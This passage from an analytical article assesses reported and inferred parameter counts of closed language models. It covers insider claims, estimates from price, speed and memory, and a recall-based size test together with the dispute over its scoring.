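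The one other real estimate of about 200 billion parameters is in Epoch AI's *frontier language models have become much smaller*, which reasons from GPT-4o's price and speed and warns that the figure could easily be off by a factor of two. Thompson now cites it as a "useful external check" on his own figure. It is a fair check on his guess, but the two aren't entirely independent, because his o1 page also relies on OpenAI's prices. Thompson also reproduces an estimate based on factual recall, which gives GPT-4o about 720 billion parameters, with a 90 percent interval that starts at 241 billion. The 200 billion figure is therefore a contested inference rather than a leak.

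Counting copies of a report as independent evidence can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a reader gives a figure a 10 percent chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 9, and each independent report triples the odds. Four independent reports would multiply the odds by 3⁴ = 81, raising them to 9 to 1, or a 90 percent chance. One report and three copies of it would only triple the odds, raising them to 1 to 3, or a 25 percent chance.

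CodeFusion, a Microsoft paper, took its figure of 20 billion parameters for GPT-3.5-turbo from a claim in *Forbes*. Microsoft quickly withdrew the paper, but Thompson's o1 page, as updated in June 2026, still describes the figure as "revealed" there. Another Microsoft paper used that page as a source.

Readers can trace a number by following the citations back to the earliest page and looking for the reason its author gives. Unrounded numbers are easier to trace. MEDEC's 1.76 trillion for GPT-4, for example, leads back to Hotz's interview, whereas a round number like 200 billion could have many sources. Copying can also remove formatting that carries meaning. Thompson puts his estimates in italics and explains that an italic "2T" means a range of roughly 1 to 3 trillion, but someone who copies the table as plain text gets only the 2 trillion.

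### The Gemini model for Apple

In November 2025, Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year for Siri* (2025) reported that Apple planned to use a Google model with 1.2 trillion parameters in Siri. It cited people with knowledge of the matter, who asked for anonymity because the talks were private. Reuters' *Apple to use Google’s AI model to run new Siri* (2025) carried the same number that day, but the two stories count as one report because Reuters credited Bloomberg for the number and got no immediate response from either company.

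People involved in the deal could well have known the figure. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI that relies largely on Bloomberg, reports that Google had modified the model to run on Apple's servers. Whoever planned those servers would have needed to know how much memory the model takes, which depends on its total parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, 1.2 trillion parameters would take up 1.2 terabytes. This is a reason to read the figure as the total parameter count, although Bloomberg's wording is ambiguous.

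Apple and Google later announced the partnership but disclosed no technical or financial details. The announcement makes the number more credible because it shows that Bloomberg's sources knew about the talks, but it doesn't confirm the number. State of AI's *why we were wrong about apple* overstates the evidence by writing that Apple "confirmed" in January 2026 that it would pay roughly $1 billion a year for a custom model of 1.2 trillion parameters.

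Even if the 1.2 trillion figure is exact, it applies to a version that Google adapted for one customer. Google's own products may run larger or smaller models under the Gemini name, so the figure is weak evidence about any publicly available Gemini model.

### What executives say about their own models and their rivals'

A chief executive usually has excellent access to the facts about a model and a strong motive to make it sound impressive. In November 2025 Elon Musk, who founded xAI, told an investment conference that the company's next model, Grok 5, would have 6 trillion parameters, and that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were both based on a model with 3 trillion. According to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*, he also promised that Grok 5 would be the smartest AI in the world "by a significant margin". Musk didn't specify whether he meant total or active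 parameters, but an executive who wants to impress investors will naturally quote the total because it is the larger number.

The 3 trillion figure deserves more weight than the 6 trillion one because it describes models that xAI had already finished. Grok 5 was still in training, and a company can change its plans, as the Cerebras chief's forecast of 100 trillion parameters for GPT-4 shows. Outside evidence also gives the lower figure some support. The recall-based estimates are 2.1 trillion for Grok 3 and 3.2 trillion for Grok 4, and 3 trillion lies within the 90 percent interval for both.

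Months before Musk spoke, Thompson had estimated both models at 3 trillion parameters, and he presents the match as evidence that his method works. The match is better evidence than an estimate nobody can check. But Grok 3 and Grok 4 share a base model, so the two matches count as one. He also writes that private contacts at several AI companies directly shape some of his entries. If a contact at xAI informed this estimate, both figures came from the company, and their agreement is little evidence for his method or the model's size.

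Training compute can't show whether Musk meant total or active parameters. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The usual formula gives 26 trillion training tokens if all 3 trillion parameters were active, and 77 trillion if 1 trillion were. Either token count is possible for a developer with that much hardware.

Sometimes a company wants its model to look small. When Google announced PaLM 2, it mentioned "fewer parameters to serve, and a lower serving cost", because customers like cheap, fast models. Musk had the same incentive by July 2026, when his company, by then called SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.5. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes him calling it "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost", a comparison with Anthropic's Opus models that is more impressive the larger people think Opus is. Grok 4.5 was priced at $2 per million input tokens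 and $6 per million output tokens, against $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.8.

A figure from Musk for a Claude model's size would therefore be much less reliable than his figure for Grok. *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026) describes how SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic computing capacity at its Colossus data center. But SpaceX could find out how much power Anthropic uses, and perhaps on which chips, without learning how many parameters Anthropic's models have. Musk might therefore be well informed about Anthropic's computing capacity, but any model size he gave would be conjecture unless he explained how he knew it.

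Executives are also less likely to be caught misstating a rival's numbers than their own company's. Their own employees, or investors who relied on the numbers, may contradict them, but a rival would have to disclose the real number to prove them wrong.

Other remarks are so vague that they rule out almost nothing. In January 2025 Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, described the pretrained model behind o1 as "a GPT-4 scale model". If he meant parameters, it had something like 1.8 trillion, nine times Thompson's guess. If he meant training compute, it could have had far fewer parameters, since Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o's compute includes its estimate for GPT-4's. He may also have meant ability.

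The grades below measure how credible each figure is as a report from someone who knew it. A conjecture may still be right, and the credibility of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o depends on the reasoning behind it.

| Claim | Who could have known | Main weakness | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2: 340 billion parameters, 3.6 trillion tokens | Whoever wrote Google's documents | Doesn't specify which of four versions | Likely |
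| Apple's Gemini: 1.2 trillion | People close to the talks | A custom version; total or active not stated | Likely |
| Grok 3 and Grok 4: 3 trillion | Musk | Total or active not stated | Likely |
| Grok 5: 6 trillion | Musk | A promise to investors about an unfinished model | Possible |
| GPT-3.5-turbo: 20 billion | No known insider | From an article older than the model | Conjecture |
| GPT-4o: 200 billion | No known insider | Began as a supposition | Conjecture |
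| Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 175 billion | No known insider | Epoch AI's guess is 400 billion | Conjecture |

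## Estimating size from price and speed

Customers of a closed model can see the price of its tokens and measure how fast they arrive. Both depend on the model's size, because a bigger model takes longer to produce each token and uses more hardware. Epoch AI used price and speed to estimate that GPT-4o has 200 billion parameters. But price and speed can depend as much on which chips the provider uses and how many people share them, which customers can't see.

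### The speed limit for one user

Before a chip can do arithmetic with a parameter, it has to fetch the parameter from memory. When a model processes a prompt, it handles all the tokens together, so one fetch serves thousands of multiplications. Writing is different, because each new token depends on the one before it. For every token, the chips have to fetch all the active parameters again, and with only one user they do very little arithmetic with each. Fetching then takes far longer than the arithmetic, which puts a ceiling on speed:

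tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active parameters

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chips can fetch from memory per second. An H100 can fetch 3.35 terabytes per second, so a server with eight of them can fetch 26.8. If a model has 200 billion active parameters stored at one byte (8 bits) each, the chips must fetch 200 gigabytes per token. That takes 7.5 milliseconds, so one user gets at most 134 tokens per second. With half a byte (4 bits) per parameter, the maximum rises to 268.

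An outsider can use the formula in reverse to estimate a model's maximum size from its speed. If tokens arrive at 134 per second from eight H100s, the model has at most 200 billion active parameters at one byte per parameter, or 400 billion at half a byte. The outsider can't tell from the speed alone which precision the model uses.

The number of chips matters too. According to the formula, a provider could reach any speed by adding more of them. In practice the chips have to stop several times in each layer to combine their results, and this takes longer when there are more chips. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, modeled the trade-off. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, with 80 layers and 16-bit weights on H100s, the simplest version of the model gives

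time per token = 0.64 ms × (√n − 1) + 42.4 ms ÷ n

where n is the number of chips. The part with the square root is communication, and the rest is fetching. Eight chips produce 155 tokens per second and 26 chips produce 234, the maximum. With 100 chips, the speed falls back to 162.

If each provider picks the best number of chips, a dense model's speed falls roughly with the square root of its parameter count. Google's measurements on its PaLM models fit this well, with shortest times per token of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds for 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models*, a summary of Erdil's paper, recommends the rule only for order-of-magnitude comparisons. Size estimates based on the rule are also fragile because they vary with the inverse square of the speed, so anything else that doubles the speed makes the model look a quarter of its true size.

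### Many users at once

Providers batch requests from many users so that one fetch of the weights serves them all. In a mixture-of-experts model, different users' tokens go to different experts, and the chips have to fetch every expert that any token in the batch uses.

If the router in the invented model with 34 billion total and 6 billion active parameters picks 2 of the 16 experts in each layer at random, a batch of 8 users uses 66 percent of the experts on average, or 23 billion parameters including the shared ones. A batch of 32 uses nearly all 34 billion. On a busy server, speed therefore depends more on the total parameters than on the active ones, although the ceiling from the active count still holds.

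DeepSeek has published enough to test the formula. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* reports that on March 1, 2025, the company described how it serves V3 and R1, which each have 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* gives the average output speed as 20 to 22 tokens per second on H800s, a version of the H100 with equally fast memory. For eight of these chips and one byte per parameter, the formula gives an upper limit of 1.3 trillion active parameters. The limit holds, but it is 34 times the active count and about twice the total. DeepSeek spread the model over more than eight chips, which would raise the limit further.

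### Price as a limit on active parameters

Batching changes cost much more than it changes speed. Suppose a provider rents eight H100s at $2 an hour each to run a dense model with 200 billion one-byte parameters. Serving one user at 134 tokens per second costs $33 per million tokens. When a hundred users share the server, the cost falls to 33 cents per million, because the server now produces a hundred tokens each time it reads the weights from memory. At about 300 users, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights, and the cost stops falling at about 11 cents.

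In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*, Reiner Pope, who heads the chip startup MatX and used to work on Google's chips, explains how to find this point for other models. The batch has to be about 300 times the ratio of total to active parameters. For GPT-4's leaked design, that would be about 1,900 users. With larger batches, the cost of the weights depends only on the active parameters.

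If the provider isn't selling at a loss, its price is at least its cost, which limits how many active parameters the model can have:

active parameters ≤ price per token × FLOP per dollar ÷ 2

The 2 in the formula is the number of operations per active parameter in a forward pass. Input prices suit the formula better than output prices because arithmetic, rather than memory, limits prompt processing. An H100 at $2 an hour and 40 percent utilization performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ 8-bit operations per dollar. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens for R1, which gives an upper limit of 390 billion active parameters, more than ten times the true number.

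The same calculation gives an upper limit of 360 billion active parameters for Gemini 3 Flash, at $0.50 per million tokens, and 5.7 trillion for Claude Fable 5.2, at $8. Price can rule out a very large active count only for cheap models, because the limit for an expensive model is so high that it excludes almost nothing. Both limits would be higher if the developer's chips were cheaper than a rented H100, as Google's own chips may be.

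Prices for long prompts also offer clues. To avoid repeating work, the chips store data about every earlier token in a conversation, called the KV cache, and must fetch it for each new token. Google charges 50 percent more for Gemini 3.1 when a prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens. Pope supposes that this is roughly where fetching the cache starts to take longer than the arithmetic. A guess of 100 billion active parameters then implies a cache of about 1,700 bytes per token, which is plausible but rather small. A guess of 500 billion implies 8,300 bytes, so the price step relates the active parameter count to the cache size per token but doesn't determine either.

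Prices for long prompts may not follow costs anyway. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI doubles its input price for GPT-5.6 models above 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charges the same at any length. (The wait before the first token arrives is separate evidence, mainly about depth.)

### Server memory as a limit on total parameters

The provider has to store all of a model's parameters, even if each token uses only a few of them. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for 640 billion parameters at one byte each if nothing else needed space. If half the memory goes to users' KV caches, 320 billion parameters will fit. A rack of 72 newer Nvidia chips has 10 to 20 terabytes, which the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, considers enough for a 5-trillion-parameter model and its cache.

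The rack matters because chips inside it exchange data about eight times as fast as chips in different racks. Pope concludes that the cost of arithmetic limits a model's active parameters, while the size of the group of closely connected chips limits its total parameters. The limit on total parameters is soft, because a provider can put some layers in one rack and pass each token to the next rack for the rest. It can also spread the experts in each layer over many servers, as DeepSeek did to process bigger batches more efficiently, according to Pandaily. An outsider who assumed that DeepSeek's model had to fit on one server of eight chips, with memory left for users' requests, would have guessed at most half of its actual 671 billion parameters.

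| Signal | Which parameters it bears on | What it can yield |
|---|---|---|
| Output speed with one user per batch | Active | An upper limit, if the chips and precision are known |
| Output speed on a busy server | Mostly total, for a mixture of experts | A loose estimate |
| Input price | Active | An upper limit, if the provider isn't losing money |
| Output price | Both, along with the KV cache | A rough comparison with similar models |
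| Server memory | Total | A soft upper limit |

### How Epoch AI sized GPT-4o

Epoch AI's December 2024 analysis combined price and speed. At the time, OpenAI was serving GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at no more than about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. These differences suggested that GPT-4o was considerably smaller than its predecessors, but they weren't enough to determine by how much.

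Epoch AI estimated GPT-4o's size by calculating what it would cost to serve GPT-4, and scaled-down versions of it, at various speeds. It assumed H200 chips, which have more and faster memory than H100s, at $3 an hour. A model about an eighth of GPT-4's size could comfortably match GPT-4o's speed at GPT-4o's price, with some profit for OpenAI. An eighth of GPT-4's 1.8 trillion parameters is about 200 billion, give or take a factor of two.

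The estimate depends on GPT-4o resembling the leaked design of GPT-4, but not on the leaks being true, because Epoch AI could have done the same calculation for an invented model of that design. The result matches the total parameter count of the dense 200-billion-parameter model that Thompson supposed, but the two models would be very different. An eighth of the leaked GPT-4 would use about 35 billion parameters for each token, whereas Thompson's model would use all 200 billion, nearly six times as many.

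Epoch AI guessed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 400 billion parameters. Anthropic served the model at about 60 tokens per second for $15 per million output tokens, and Epoch AI thought a very well optimized provider might just break even serving the original GPT-4 on those terms. The guess is much lower than the 1.8 trillion reported for GPT-4 mainly because Epoch AI assumed that Anthropic was making a substantial profit, though it also considered how little the model slowed down with long prompts. If Anthropic had been charging close to cost, the model could have been more than four times as large.

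Erdil, who also wrote the 2024 analysis, later published a more detailed model that covers communication between chips, KV caches and mixtures of experts. It predicts the speed and cost at which a competitive provider would serve a given language model on H100s at $2 an hour. All the predictions below use 8-bit weights except the one for GPT-4, which uses 16-bit weights.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
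|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 107 | $0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 116 | $1.10 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 61 | $1.31 |
| GPT-4 (leaked design) | 1.8 trillion | 280 billion | 61 | $4.53 |

Judged by speed alone, DeepSeek-V3 would look slightly smaller than Llama 3 70B, and Llama 3.1 405B would be indistinguishable from GPT-4. Adding cost separates both pairs, which is a good reason to use price and speed together. However, an outsider would need costs to do this, and only prices are available.

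Erdil compared a simple version of the model with real services. The fastest provider using Nvidia chips ran Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second and Llama 3 70B at about 150. Both speeds were within a factor of two of the predicted maximum, and the prices appeared to be less than twice the cost of renting the chips. The results are encouraging for dense models that several companies compete to serve. A developer that is the only source of its model has less reason to price close to cost.

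### Size from price alone

A simpler approach skips the hardware and fits a curve of price against size. *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing* (Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti, June 2026) did this with input prices for models of known size. Parameter count explained 46 percent of the variation in price on a logarithmic scale. The ordinary correlation between the two rose from 0.38 for 2024 models to 0.80 for 2026 models, which could suggest that the approach is improving.

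Its estimates for closed models are hard to believe. It puts Claude Opus 4.6 at 46 trillion parameters, with a range of 14 to 150 trillion, and GPT-5.2 Pro at 145 quadrillion. Even at half a byte each, 46 trillion parameters would need 23 terabytes, more than a rack of 72 chips holds. Because it fits a separate curve for each year, it also puts GPT-5.2 at 74 trillion and GPT-5.4 at only 11 trillion, although GPT-5.4 is more expensive.

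Premoli and colleagues concede that the last figure is probably wrong and attribute it to a price far above any in their data. Much smaller estimates are also doubtful. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the largest open-weight models, has 1.6 trillion parameters, so the researchers had few or no known models at most of the sizes they estimated. Prices also rise more slowly than size, so estimating size from price magnifies any markup. Doubling the price quadruples the estimate on the 2026 curve and multiplies it by eight on the 2025 curve.

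### What else changes price and speed

The choice of chips can affect the cost of serving a model more than its size does. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* puts the cost of serving that model at 50 tokens per second per user at $4.38 per million tokens, counting both input and output. Its companion pages, *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* and *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300*, give $0.34 and $0.35. All three figures are for the same weights, precision and speed. Memory probably explains much of the gap, since R1 doesn't fit on one server of eight H100s but fits on eight H200s.

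Speed also depends on the system running the model. Narahari (2026), in *What Actually Determines LLM Inference Speed in 2026?*, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured the same 31-billion-parameter model at 870 tokens per second on one system and 3,431 on another. Under the square-root rule, the size estimate from the faster system would be nearly 16 times smaller.

When several companies serve a closed model, outsiders can compare its speed across their services. Artificial Analysis measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 54 tokens per second on Amazon's service, 51 on Microsoft's and 50 on Anthropic's own. If the model ran on eight H100s with one byte per parameter, 54 tokens per second would imply at most about 500 billion active parameters. The similar speeds might reflect the model itself, or they might reflect how providers use their chips. According to Pope, providers tend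 to fill their chips' memory with weights and KV caches and read all of it once per token, which takes about 20 milliseconds on many generations of chips. This gives about 50 tokens per second whatever the model's size.

Load and the provider's choice of batch size have a similar effect. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* explains that bigger batches produce more tokens per chip but make each user wait longer. In the R1 tests, an H100 produced 74 tokens per second in total when each user got 50, and up to 1,376 when users could get less. Heavy load makes speeds change with the time of day, so the fastest of many measurements comes closest to the hardware's limit. Outsiders may not be able to detect a deliberate choice of batch size unless the developer sells more than one speed. Claude Fable 5.2's fast mode runs at up to 2.5 times the normal speed, and an outsider who knew only the two speeds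 would infer sizes about six times apart.

Speculative decoding speeds up a model without changing its output. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those before the first it rejects. If each drafted token has an 80 percent chance of passing, a draft of four yields about three tokens per pass. Erdil calculates that the technique makes Llama 3 70B 66 percent faster at the same cost and doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B. His detailed model of inference couldn't account for the best real performance of Llama 3 70B without something like it. Outsiders can look for speculative decoding by timing a model on predictable text, such as a long list it has to copy, and on text that is hard to guess. If the model isn't using drafts, the two speeds should be about the same.

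Quantization is harder to detect. For a fixed number of chips, halving the bytes per parameter doubles the speed limit. If the provider also adjusts the number of chips, Erdil's simple formula for large models gives a gain of only about 26 percent, because communication takes as long as before. A sudden gain in speed and small changes in a model's answers would together suggest quantization, but a new version of the model could cause both. Unless the developer has disclosed the precision, it is safer to give one estimate for 8 bits and another for 4.

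Profit margins affect prices but not speed. DeepSeek estimated that serving its models cost $87,072 a day and would have brought in $562,027 a day if it had charged R1's prices for every token. Treating those prices as costs would have overestimated the costs by a factor of 6.5. A large price cut can mean that the old price was well above cost, but it can also reflect a smaller model or better chips. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that Anthropic charged a third as much per token for Claude Opus 4.5 as for its predecessor, without disclosing the size of either.

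Prices also depend on competition. Willison notes that GPT-6.2 Astra costs exactly as much per token as Claude Fable 5.2, and that each model's price is 80 percent of its predecessor's. OpenAI and Anthropic are much more likely to have matched each other's prices than to have built models of the same size and cut their costs by the same fraction.

Reasoning models can distort a speed measurement because they write hidden tokens before the answer. Suppose a model writes 1,000 hidden tokens and then a 200-token answer, all at 100 tokens per second. The response takes 12 seconds, and dividing the visible tokens by that time gives 17 tokens per second. By the square-root rule, the model would look about 36 times its true size. A long pause before the answer and a bill for more output tokens than the answer contains are signs of hidden tokens. Turning reasoning off, or timing only the visible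 text once it starts to arrive, avoids the error.

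## Estimating size from what a model has memorized

Outsiders can estimate a model's size from how much it has memorized. Without web search, a model has to answer from facts stored in its parameters, and each parameter can store only a limited amount. Unlike price and speed, the amount memorized doesn't change when a provider buys faster chips or accepts a lower profit. Two methods from spring 2026 take this approach, one using obscure facts and the other famous books.

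### How much a parameter can store

*Physics of Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, used controlled experiments to measure how much factual information language models can store. It found a capacity of 2 bits per parameter, even with 8-bit parameters. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) Morris and colleagues later estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter.

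Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, uses this limit to estimate model size. Suppose a model has to give the year a museum opened, and can guess only that it was between 1500 and 2025. Picking one year out of about 500 takes about 9 bits, since 2⁹ is 512. At 2 bits per parameter, storing the year takes four or five parameters. Better reasoning can't reduce that number, because nothing else the model knows implies the year. In arithmetic, by contrast, a model that learns the general procedure can solve problems it has never seen. This is why models of a fixed size keep improving on ordinary benchmarks, and why recall of obscure facts should be a steadier guide to size.

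The storage limit alone gives a lower bound that is too low to be useful. At 9 bits each, all 1,400 facts in Li's test would fit into 6,300 parameters. But those facts are only a sample, and a model that has memorized when one obscure museum opened has presumably memorized a vast number of equally obscure facts. Nobody can count them all, so the method relies on a curve fitted to models of known size, as estimates from benchmark scores do.

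### Seven tiers of questions

The test has seven tiers of 200 questions each. Li sorted the questions using six models of increasing ability. A question is in tier 3, for example, if a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters answers it correctly but one with 7.6 billion doesn't. Tier 7 contains the questions that none of the six could answer.

GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions but couldn't write the hardest ones, because a model can't write questions about facts it hasn't memorized. Li based the hardest questions on Wikidata, a public database of facts, and on records of computer science researchers. To answer a question about a researcher, a model must give the person's subfield and one paper, system, institution or co-author.

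The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two open-weight models and GPT-5.5.

| Tier | Sorting model that can answer | Example | Gemma 3 12B | DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Capital of Norway | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 94 | 99 | 100 |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | Founding year of Hunan Normal University | 48 | 96 | 99 |
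| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | First year of the journal *Cancer* | 24 | 89 | 96 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 7 | 64 | 95 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 5 | 23 | 67 |
| 7 | None | Country of Tadekho Hill | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| Average | | | 40.0 | 68.8 | 82.6 |

To run the test, an outsider sends the questions to a model at temperature zero, has another model grade the answers, and averages the seven percentages. In the current version of the paper, Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models from 19 developers, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

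score = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(N)

Here N is the total number of parameters in billions. The fit has an R² of 0.910, meaning that differences in size (on a logarithmic scale) account for 91 percent of the variation in scores. To estimate size from a score, we rearrange the formula:

N = 10^((score − 24.2) / 15.9)

GPT-5.5's score of 82.6 gives an estimate of 10^3.67 billion parameters, or about 4.7 trillion. A tenfold increase in parameters adds 15.9 points to the score, so one extra point raises the size estimate by 16 percent and ten extra points multiply it by 4.3.

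In leave-one-out validation, the median error was a factor of 1.48. The estimate was within a factor of two for 72 percent of the models and within a factor of three for 86 percent. The 90 percent prediction interval extends a factor of 3.2 in either direction, which is equivalent to about eight points on the test. For GPT-5.5, it runs from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters.

These estimates are of total parameters, whereas a model's price mostly constrains estimates of its active parameters. Among the 41 mixture-of-experts (MoE) models in the calibration set, total parameters accounted for 67 percent of the variation in scores and active parameters for only 41 percent. We would expect this if a model's facts are spread across all its experts.

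The leaks about GPT-4 allow a rough check of this method. GPT-4's score of 68.6 corresponds to 620 billion parameters, about a third of the reported 1.8 trillion. The 90 percent interval, 190 billion to 2.0 trillion, barely includes the leaked figure.

### The dispute over GPT-5.5

The test became known for a much higher estimate in the first version of Li's paper, which put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent interval of 3.2 to 28.7 trillion. That version appeared in April 2026, the same month as the model, which was released on April 23 according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). The estimate spread quickly on Twitter, though it was six times the size of the largest model in the calibration set. The recall-based estimates that others have repeated for GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Grok 4 also come from that version. The current line puts GPT-4o at 390 billion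 parameters, about half the original estimate.

The first version used a different scoring rule. To discourage guessing, it deducted a point for a wrong answer but not for a refusal, so a model that guessed instead of refusing could score below zero on a hard tier. According to the paper, negative tier scores counted in full, but the code replaced them with zero.

In May 2026, two outside researchers, whom Li thanks under the screen names Sturb and LawrenceC, reran the analysis and found this discrepancy. A small model that answers 5 percent of a tier correctly and 95 percent incorrectly should score −90, but the code would record 0. Small models guess more often than large ones when they don't know the answer, so the floor at zero raised their averages most and flattened the line. Ten times the parameters added about 15 points with the floor and about 28 without it. A closed model that scores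 ten points above a known model therefore looks 4.8 times its size with the floor, but only 2.3 times its size without it.

The two researchers also flagged 131 questions, about 9 percent of the total, as ambiguous or wrong. Most were about computer scientists who share a name with another researcher. One asked for the highest peak in Bangladesh, but newer surveys had changed the answer.

Removing the floor and the flagged questions lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent interval of 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 4.0 to 1.1 trillion. The floor had caused most of the inflation. Removing it alone reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning from 8.8 to 1.9 trillion.

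The researchers did not present 1.5 trillion as the model's true size. Their corrected line fit the known models less well than the original, with an R² of 0.82 instead of 0.92, and its prediction interval was nearly twice as wide. They concluded that the estimates were too sensitive to scoring choices.

Li largely agreed in a public reply. He said his AI agents had produced the paper, code and dataset in about four days, as a test of what they could do, and that nobody had reviewed the work before he posted it. When he recalculated GPT-5.5's size with different penalties, with and without the floor, and with either all the open models or only the MoE models, his estimates ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He conceded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

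The revised paper removes the penalty, so no tier score can be negative and the floor makes no difference. It also drops 89 faulty questions, leaving 1,311. This version gives the estimate of 4.7 trillion. Li defends scoring without a penalty on the ground that it leaves nothing to adjust, so nobody can tune the rule toward a desired answer. That is a good safeguard against tuning, but it doesn't show that the new rule measures size better than the alternatives. The revised paper also reports how other rules perform on the cleaned questions:

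| Penalty for a wrong answer | Negative tier scores | R² on known models | GPT-5.5 (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cannot occur | 0.910 | 4.7 |
| 0.25 | Set to zero | 0.936 | 4.1 |
| 0.25 | Counted in full | 0.931 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | Set to zero | 0.935 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | Counted in full | 0.905 | 2.2 |
| 1 | Set to zero | 0.934 | 4.9 |
| 1 | Counted in full | 0.830 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Counted in full | 0.723 | 0.97 |

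All the rules with an R² above 0.9 put GPT-5.5 between 2.2 and 4.9 trillion parameters. The estimates of 1.5 trillion and below come from rules that predict the sizes of known models less well, so they deserve less weight. The 9.7 trillion figure now has little support, since even the original rule, with a full penalty and the floor, gives only 4.9 trillion with cleaner questions and a slightly different calibration set. The most reasonable estimate from the test is 2 to 5 trillion, but this range reflects only the choice of scoring rule. The full uncertainty is much wider because the fitted line also has error.

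### What survived the reanalysis

The two researchers still considered the basic idea sound, and even their corrected scores rose strongly with model size. They also confirmed that recall at a given size has not improved over time. They refitted the data with adjustments for developer and model family, and in every version recall changed by no more than 0.4 points a month in either direction.

Li's revised estimate, from 100 open-weight models with known release dates, is that recall scores rose 0.13 points a month among models of the same size, with a 95 percent interval from −0.04 to 0.33. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models of the same size gained about 2 points a month. Even at the top of Li's interval, a model would look only 1.8 times as large as one of the same size released a year earlier. Size estimates from recall tests therefore go out of date much more slowly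 than estimates from ordinary benchmarks.

The finding about total and active parameters also held up, but less firmly. Most of the MoE models in the calibration set have 10 to 40 billion active parameters, and a range that narrow makes any relationship with scores look weak. The researchers pointed out that in the first version's data, using active instead of total parameters raised the typical prediction error by only about 13 percent.

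Comparisons between successive models from one company depend less on the scoring rule than estimates of absolute size do. GPT-5.4 scored 72.3, which corresponds to about 1.1 trillion parameters on the current line, so GPT-5.5 looks 4.4 times as large. OpenAI doubled the input price for GPT-5.5, from $2.50 to $5 per million tokens, which is consistent with a larger model but could have other causes.

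### When a model refuses to answer

The current rule gives a refusal the same zero as a wrong answer, so models that refuse more often look smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9, which corresponds to an estimated 236 billion parameters. The estimates for the three previous Opus models were much larger, at 890 billion (Opus 4.5), 1.3 trillion (Opus 4.6) and 538 billion (Opus 4.7). Anthropic may have made Opus 4.8 smaller, but the test can't distinguish a smaller model from one that refuses more often.

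Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1. These scores correspond to 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters, a 22-fold difference. In tier 5, Sonnet 4 refused to answer 85 percent of the questions, compared with 15 percent for the older model. Li attributes most of the gap to refusals, assuming that Sonnet 4 knows at least as much as the earlier model.

Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 make an even better example. Anthropic describes 4.1 as the result of further training on Opus 4, so the two presumably have the same number of parameters. The test gives four different sizes for them:

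| Model | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 49 billion | 209 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 101 billion | 841 billion |

The highest is 17 times the lowest. Extended reasoning can't add parameters, but it may help a model retrieve a fact and can change how willing the model is to answer. GPT-5.5, by contrast, scored 82.6 both with and without extended reasoning. Testing a model both ways is an easy check, and a large gap between the two scores suggests that the model's score reflects more than its size.

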